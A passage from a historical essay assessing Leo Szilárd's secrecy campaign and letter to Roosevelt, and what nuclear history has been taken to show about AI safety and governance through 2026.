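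MIRI's verdict that Szilárd probably slowed Germany "in expectation", though perhaps without much effect, therefore seems right. In 1940 nobody in New York could know that Germany would stay so far behind. If its leaders had funded a full programme, a working graphite reactor could have saved them years of waiting for heavy water. Keeping one measurement out of print took little effort and made that less likely.

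### What secrecy cost

British scientists also didn't know about the graphite findings. The French physicists who fled to Britain in 1940 favoured heavy water, and the British followed them until the Americans corrected the mistake. Szilárd's original plan would have avoided this, because friendly laboratories would have exchanged the papers they withheld from publication.

The halt in publication could also reveal the secret. Ord writes that Soviet scientists inferred an American bomb project when the names of prominent physicists and chemists began to disappear from journals. He dates this to 1940, but the best-known case is from 1942. Georgy Flerov, a physicist serving in the Soviet air force, looked for responses to his own work on fission, found that the leading American scientists had stopped publishing, and wrote to Stalin urging him to build a bomb. The harm was probably limited,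 since the revived Soviet project had only about 20 scientists in 1943 and learned far more from spies than from the missing papers.

Government secrecy hurt Szilárd most. Harold Urey, a Columbia chemist working on separating uranium-235, had orders not to discuss with Fermi and Szilárd whether anyone could produce it in quantity. Szilárd thought this was why no American physicist could tell the government that a uranium-235 bomb was practical, and why the work stayed a low priority until the British did so. He may have blamed the rules too much, since he was explaining his own side's failure. He had spent over a year asking officials to take secrecy seriously, but the rules they eventually applied to him went well beyond what he had proposed in 1939.

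### The letter to Roosevelt

In July 1939 Szilárd's calculations suggested that uranium and graphite could sustain a chain reaction, and he and Wigner worried that Germany would buy uranium from the Belgian Congo. Einstein knew the Queen of the Belgians, so they drove out to Long Island to ask him to warn her. Einstein had not heard of a chain reaction but quickly saw what it meant. Alexander Sachs, an economist with connections in the White House, then advised Szilárd to write to Roosevelt instead and offered to deliver the letter. Szilárd drafted a short version and a long one. Einstein signed the long one, dated 2 August.

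Sachs did not see Roosevelt until October. Roosevelt then set up the Advisory Committee on Uranium, a small group with army and navy members under Lyman Briggs, the director of the National Bureau of Standards. The committee's first meeting, on 21 October, suggests that this was not the response of a man of action, although the US Department of Energy's *Manhattan Project* (2010) treats it as one.

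Szilárd had come for official approval, which he hoped would help him raise private money. When the subject of funds came up anyway, he said he needed about $2,000 for graphite, and perhaps $6,000 including the experiments that would follow. Colonel Adamson, the army's representative, replied with a long speech arguing that morale, not weapons, wins wars. Wigner said that in that case perhaps somebody should cut the army's budget, and Adamson told them they could have the $2,000.

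The committee's report of 1 November mentioned a bomb as a possibility and recommended buying 4 tons of graphite and 50 tons of uranium oxide, according to Atomic Archive's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*. The first payment was $6,000, about three dollars in every million that the American programme eventually spent, and it did not reach Columbia until the spring of 1940. Fermi worked on cosmic rays while he waited. In the draft notes *America 1938 through November 1940*, Szilárd wrote that nobody in the United States did any experiments on setting up a chain reaction between June 1939 and April 1940.

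Things went little better afterwards. In June 1940 Briggs called together a group of scientific advisers and dissolved it at its first meeting. He explained that if the work failed, Congress might ask why he had spent money on the advice of people who were not long-standing citizens. Columbia got a $40,000 contract only in November, after a reorganisation had put Briggs's committee under Vannevar Bush, the engineer who ran the new National Defense Research Committee.

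### Whether the letter changed the timeline

Wellerstein argues that very little would have changed without the letter. By early 1941 the Uranium Committee had concluded that a bomb was possible in theory but unlikely soon. The impetus came from Britain's MAUD Committee, which had found that a bomb made of uranium-235 would be much easier to build. Its report went to Briggs, who did not share it with his scientists. Oliphant travelled to the United States later in 1941 to find out what had happened to the report, and began persuading influential Americans himself. Bush then took control of uranium research from the Uranium Committee and accelerated it, and by late 1942 the army was running a project to produce bombs.

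Oliphant's visit may get too much credit. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* says that Bush received a draft of the MAUD report through his London office in July 1941, so Briggs's copy was not the only one. Either way, the decisive argument was British and built on work by Frisch and Peierls that owed nothing to Einstein's letter. The spending is consistent with this, since by Ord's figures the American programme cost $15 million in its first three years of government support and about $1.8 billion in the next three.

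Wellerstein also thinks that a similar committee would have appeared anyway, perhaps at the Naval Research Laboratory, which was already interested. This claim is weaker, because Fermi had briefed the navy in the spring of 1939 and nothing came of it. When Szilárd asked the navy for money in July, an adviser told him there was almost no way it could support such research. Einstein's name and Sachs's access got a response after these two ordinary approaches had failed.

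The best argument for the letter is that it gave American physicists a head start, which made the British report more useful when it arrived. The first $6,000 paid for the graphite that Fermi measured, and that work led to the reactor of December 1942 and to the plutonium in the Nagasaki bomb. Wellerstein acknowledged to Grace that the committee also involved scientists in uranium research who might otherwise have been doing other war work.

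The size of this head start is hard to estimate. Szilárd had borrowed $2,000 from a friend for radium in early 1939, and might have raised the same amount for graphite. But his wealthier friends had turned him down when he sought money for the radium, and in October 1939 Union Carbide refused to lend him any graphite. The letter may have brought the reactor forward by a few months, or waiting for Washington may have taken as much time as the letter saved. A few months would not have affected the danger Szilárd had in mind, since Germany had no bomb and surrendered before the Americans tested theirs, but they could have determined whether the bombs were ready before the war with Japan ended.

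## 2015–2026: what the case has been taken to show about AI

In 2016, AI Impacts checked how well Szilárd's patent, secrecy campaign and letter matched the six features that sceptics had seen in AI safety work. It called the patent "a reasonably good example", meaning that it belonged in the same class as AI safety efforts. AI Impacts left the question of how such efforts turn out for later.

The patent fits because the threat was fairly new in 1934 and other scientists took little interest in it for at least five years. Szilárd could also expect the danger to arrive abruptly, with few chances to learn from mistakes. His forecast was complicated because it depended on an unknown nuclear process, a way to turn that process into a weapon, and a war in which somebody would use the weapon.

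It is less clear how specific Szilárd's solution was to the threat of a bomb. Keeping a patent secret is useless if no bomb is coming, but AI Impacts thought he arguably meant the patent to speed up research at home, which has other uses. The score for specificity therefore depends on his motive. If he mainly wanted secrecy, as seems likelier by 1936, the patent was a more specific solution than AI Impacts allowed.

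AI Impacts gave the secrecy campaign and the letter most of the same scores, on the grounds that the problem was the same. This seems too generous, because a lot had changed by 1939. Wigner, Teller and Weisskopf shared Szilárd's worry, and laboratories in three countries agreed to delay publication. Szilárd also learned within days or weeks whether a colleague or an official would cooperate, though he learned almost nothing about Germany. He can hardly have thought the danger was fifteen years away, since according to the letter to Roosevelt, a chain reaction was almost certainly achievable "in the immediate future". The table uses AI Impacts' scores for the patent and lowers those for the two later efforts.

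| Feature | Patent (1934–36) | Secrecy campaign (1939–40) | Letter (1939) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | Strong | Strong | Strong |
| Low scientific concern | Strong | Partial | Partial |
| Complex prediction | Strong | Partial | Partial |
| Specificity of solution | Fairly strong | Strong | Weak |
| Low feedback | Strong | Partial | Partial |
| Early action | Plausible | Weak | Weak |

All three efforts reached their immediate goals. The secrecy campaign probably did the most good, while the patent, which fits the six features best, had no visible effect on the danger. A sceptic about very early action would expect this, though three efforts by one man are far too few to establish a pattern.

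AI Impacts also considered H. G. Wells's *The World Set Free* and rated it a "moderately good example". Wells published the novel in 1914 and set its atomic war in 1956, so it easily passes the test of early action. It is weak on specificity, because people write novels for many reasons and Wells may not have been trying to prevent anything. Its clearest practical effect was on Szilárd.

### What one famous case can show

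The main objection to drawing conclusions from Szilárd is that people remember him because he was right. Suppose 100 people try to prevent a distant danger and 10 of them succeed. If half the successes become famous but only one failure in fifty does, historians will know of about five successes and two failures. Anyone who counted only the famous cases would put the success rate above 70%, when it was 10%.

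Szilárd's case is weak evidence of how often such efforts succeed, because it was not picked at random and was not a clear success. Even if it had been both, someone who began by thinking every success rate equally likely, and then saw only this case, would have a 95% range from about 16% to 99%.

The study still shows that a person can foresee a new kind of weapon years ahead, act on the forecast and get other people to cooperate. It also shows where such an effort can fail, which a success rate would not. Selecting a famous case makes the disappointing parts of the record slightly more informative. If cases with large effects are more likely to become famous, and a famous case turns out to have had modest effects, large effects may be rare. I would not put much weight on this, because Szilárd would be famous for the chain reaction even if he had never tried to keep anything secret.

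Ord, who cites Grace's report for its detailed analysis of the secrecy campaign, acknowledges a similar bias in his own list of people who changed the course of the bomb's development, which begins with Szilárd. He warns that the list favours people who turned out to have large effects, so it does not show how much influence a concerned and dedicated person could expect to have. To judge that, he looks at what the atomic scientists tried to do, including the attempts that failed. He concludes that they had considerable foresight and some notable successes but did not obviously make things better overall.

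Ord can compare the five major powers that tried to develop the bomb during the war, which gives his report an advantage over a study of one man. The comparison helps in judging how hard each step was, but much less in judging Szilárd's influence, since only one country received the letter. Ord also recommends looking at other cases, such as radar, the space race and the sequencing of the human genome.

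Ord draws his most direct lesson for AI from Soviet spying. He estimates that even a group with security as good as that at Los Alamos would lose its key ideas to rivals within two months to two years. If so, a leading AI developer could not count on keeping its lead long enough to make a powerful system safe after building it, and would have to do safety research during development. Ord acknowledges that the Soviet Union had unusual advantages, including a large network of sympathisers.

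This is compatible with Grace's more favourable view of secrecy. Szilárd was trying to keep results out of journals that German physicists read, and Germany seems to have accomplished little by spying. Withholding papers can work against a rival that relies on published research, but not against one that has spies in the laboratory.

### A race against a rival who was not running

Haydn Belfield, a researcher on existential risk, argues in *Are you really in a race?* (Belfield 2022) that Szilárd and his colleagues helped to start a race against an opponent who had dropped out. Germany decided against a full bomb programme in June 1942, partly because its physicists expected to need three or four years and partly because the war effort needed the materials and workers elsewhere. The Manhattan Project therefore did not deter a German bomb. In Belfield's view, its main effect was to bring nuclear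 weapons forward, perhaps by a decade. He wonders whether international control would have had better prospects if the bomb had arrived after Stalin's death in 1953.

He pairs this with the "missile gap" of the late 1950s. Daniel Ellsberg, then an analyst at the RAND Corporation, believed secret estimates that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of intercontinental missiles. In 1961 a new estimate put the Soviet number at four, when the United States had about forty. Belfield fears that people who worry about AI could make the same mistake and support a crash programme to build advanced AI because they believe a less careful rival is close behind. Such a programme would have cost the United States about $84 billion a year when he wrote, if it had taken the same share of the economy as the Manhattan Project did at its peak.

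Belfield cites a 2015 work by Grace only for that share of the economy. He also overstates the letter, describing it as advocating a Manhattan Project when it requested contact between the government and physicists and help in finding money for experiments. If scientists' fear of Germany brought the bomb forward by years, it did so mostly through the British work that began with Frisch and Peierls. Because they shared that fear, Belfield's warning still holds, but Szilárd is not the best example of it.

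Readers raised two other objections in the comments. The first was that Belfield was judging with hindsight, since in 1939 nobody could rule out a German bomb and the consequences of being wrong were enormous. Belfield agreed that the scientists were arguably right to act on what they knew. Ord agrees, and notes that Germany had the resources, since it spent more on its V-2 rockets than the United States spent on the bomb. The second objection was that Belfield had chosen two cases that supported his view and said little about errors in the opposite direction, such as the American estimate that the Soviet Union would need a decade to build a bomb. Belfield replied that he was offering a cautionary tale, not a claim about how often such mistakes happen.

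There is still a good argument for finding out what a rival is doing, and for being willing to stop. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist at Los Alamos, resigned after learning in late 1944 that there was no German programme to deter. He was the only scientist to do so. Ord adds a similar case from 1943, when American scientists did not know what Germany was doing. They feared it might use radioactive material to poison food supplies, and began theoretical work on such a weapon themselves.

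Belfield also warns that secrecy can keep a mistaken race going, because people who know the rival has stopped cannot tell anyone else. Szilárd had wanted to keep results from Germany, but by the end of the war secrecy was also keeping American scientists from learning that Germany was not a threat.

It is also possible that nobody's choices changed the date of the first bomb very much. Once physicists knew about fission, people in at least six countries thought of a bomb, and new technologies usually become cheaper until several groups can afford them. On this view, a crash programme produces the bomb a few years earlier at great expense, and without one several countries might have built it at about the same time. That would limit what anyone could achieve by delay, but a year or two could still have decided the question in 1940, which was whether Germany would have a bomb before the war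 ended.

### Expertise without authority

In their report "The Scientists, the Statesmen, and the Bomb", Samo Burja and Zachary Lerangis find that the scientists' attempts to influence policy mostly failed. Langosco (2022), in *Linkpost*, quotes their conclusion that "in order to reliably affect decision-making, you must yourself be the decision-maker". He accepts only a weaker version, that anyone who wants influence needs a good understanding of the institutions involved.

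Palladium's *Leo Szilard’s Failed Quest to Build a Ruling Class* (2021) tells much the same story. Since the 1920s Szilárd had dreamed of a "Bund", a society of gifted and selfless people who would guide the state. In a text sent with the Einstein letter, he suggested that Roosevelt appoint someone to liaise with the physicists and implied that it should be him, but Roosevelt's staff chose Briggs.

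The men who later ran the programme ignored advice that came from outside official channels. In England in early 1941, James Conant, Bush's deputy, broke off a conversation with a scientist who was urging him to speed up fission research, because the scientist was bypassing those channels. Bush received an unofficial draft of the British report in July 1941 but disregarded it, and went to Roosevelt only when the official version arrived months later. This helps to explain why the draft did not lead to a decision until October.

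Szilárd was no more successful in 1945. He got an appointment at the White House through acquaintances of Truman's in Kansas City, but Truman sent him to James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state. Szilárd argued against using the bomb on Japan and asked that a group of scientists advise the Cabinet. Byrnes later wrote that Szilárd's manner and his wish to take part in policymaking had made a bad impression.

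Niels Bohr had much more prestige and a better reception, but he failed too. In 1944 he urged Roosevelt and Churchill to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb, hoping to avoid an arms race. Ord writes that Bohr convinced Roosevelt and that Churchill then blocked the plan. If Roosevelt was convinced, he did not stay convinced, since in September he and Churchill agreed to keep the project secret and have Bohr watched.

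Szilárd's record counts against the strong version of the thesis. He had no authority over Fermi, Anderson or Turner, but all three withheld results at his request. Oliphant had no authority in Washington and still helped to get the American programme moving. The weaker version fits the evidence better, because Szilárd could persuade physicists by understanding how they judged one another, but he expected officials to work the same way. Bush, who knew how Washington worked, got Roosevelt's approval for a new research agency in under ten minutes.

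According to Palladium, the campaign Szilárd began after the war contributed to civilian control of atomic energy, and he helped to found several lasting institutions. One was the Federation of Atomic Scientists, now the Federation of American Scientists, which has since taken up the comparison between nuclear weapons and AI.

### Nuclear comparisons in 2025 and 2026

Hatz's *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for governing AI from nuclear history, including Grace's report and Ord's. Hatz reads Grace as finding that Szilárd had "at best limited or ambiguous success", although his campaign probably contributed to later censorship and made physicists more aware of how others might use their research.

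Critics often object that AI is too different from nuclear weapons for the comparison to help. AI is software with uses across the economy, private companies develop it, and outsiders would find it hard to monitor. Hatz replies that most researchers are not looking for a policy to copy. Some borrow concepts such as deterrence, while others look for warnings in cases like the Baruch Plan, a 1946 proposal for international control of atomic energy that the Soviet Union rejected as an attempt to preserve American dominance. Others use the history to show that governments have seriously discussed radical proposals before.

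That is a fair defence, but Hatz's method is biased towards it. The review covers only works that draw on the nuclear case and make recommendations for AI, so anyone who studied the history and found nothing useful would not appear. It describes how researchers use the analogy but doesn't test whether policies based on it work better. Hatz also reports the problem of having only one case, and notes that recent work has moved from the 1940s to later treaties and inspection agencies.

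The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) summarises a discussion on 10 February 2026 among more than 60 people from government, industry, universities and think tanks. They found the nuclear analogy "informative and incomplete". The difference most relevant to Szilárd is who builds the technology. He wrote to a government that could take over fission research and eventually did. Participants pointed out that the American government is not the main builder of AI and cannot rely on central secrecy or direct control to manage it. They doubted that anyone could create an equivalent of the nuclear non-proliferation system for AI, and preferred smaller steps such as voluntary commitments and regular exchanges between experts.

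In a paper for the same meeting, Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace warned against drawing too many lessons from the start of the nuclear age. Inspectors can say roughly how much plutonium a country needs for a bomb, but nobody can say as clearly how much computing power makes an AI system dangerous. AI may also never have a moment like Hiroshima, which left no doubt that the technology had arrived. Its effects might spread gradually, as electricity's did.

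### The six features in December 2026

Two of the six features, one of which is low scientific concern, describe AI safety work much less well than they did in 2015. In late 2023 Grace and her colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. Between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question wording, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. That is far from a consensus, and the survey is now three years old, but Szilárd had far less support in 1934.

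The other is early action. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wrote in its "Q3.5 Timelines Update" that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown. Anyone who accepts this and starts work now is acting about one year ahead rather than fifteen. People who began in the early 2000s may count as early.

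Feedback has also partly improved, because developers can test each model before release and correct some of the problems they find. But the original worry was about a system so capable that nobody could recover from its first serious failure, and tests on weaker models may not reveal how such a system would behave. Specificity was always mixed, because some safety research is useful even without the feared risk. More of it is useful in this way now that companies sell AI systems and need them to follow instructions. Novelty and complexity still apply. If anything, the forecast is harder than Szilárd's, since Frisch and Peierls could estimate the power of a bomb on paper and nobody can do the same for a future AI system.

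Sceptics argued that efforts with all six features rarely succeed. That argument now applies to less of the field, and so does any encouragement drawn from Szilárd's patent. AI safety in 2026 has more in common with his position in 1939, when the danger seemed close and some of his colleagues shared his concern.

### The disclosure of 5 December 2026

A recent decision by two AI companies resembles both of Szilárd's moves in 1939, although the comparison is my own. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always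 existed'* that the companies will not publish their methods.

Like Szilárd, Anthropic and OpenAI warned a government and withheld results that an adversary could use. But the companies were withholding their own results, whereas Szilárd had to persuade competing laboratories to keep quiet, and a single refusal ended his international pact. The official response was also much faster. Szilárd waited months for $6,000, whereas the government published its own warning on 2 December, three days before the companies' statement. This speed had a drawback. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reported that conflicting warnings unsettled markets that week.

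Another difference is that Szilárd wanted help with research that could lead to the weapon he feared, whereas the companies want everyone to move to newer cryptographic standards without the weaknesses. This move is purely defensive, and people can measure its progress. The companies plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027.

Announcing the discovery still told rivals that there are weaknesses to find and that AI can find them. Ord argues that one of the most important secrets about the atomic bomb was that it was possible, because governments hesitated to spend heavily on something that might not work. The companies could hardly have kept their discovery secret, since people will not replace their cryptography without a reason.

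Two companies found weaknesses separately, which suggests that others will too, as happened with the chain reaction in 1939. Withholding the methods can therefore only delay their discovery by others. The value of the delay depends on how many systems switch before someone else works out the methods, whereas in 1939 no comparable repair could have protected a city from an atomic bomb.
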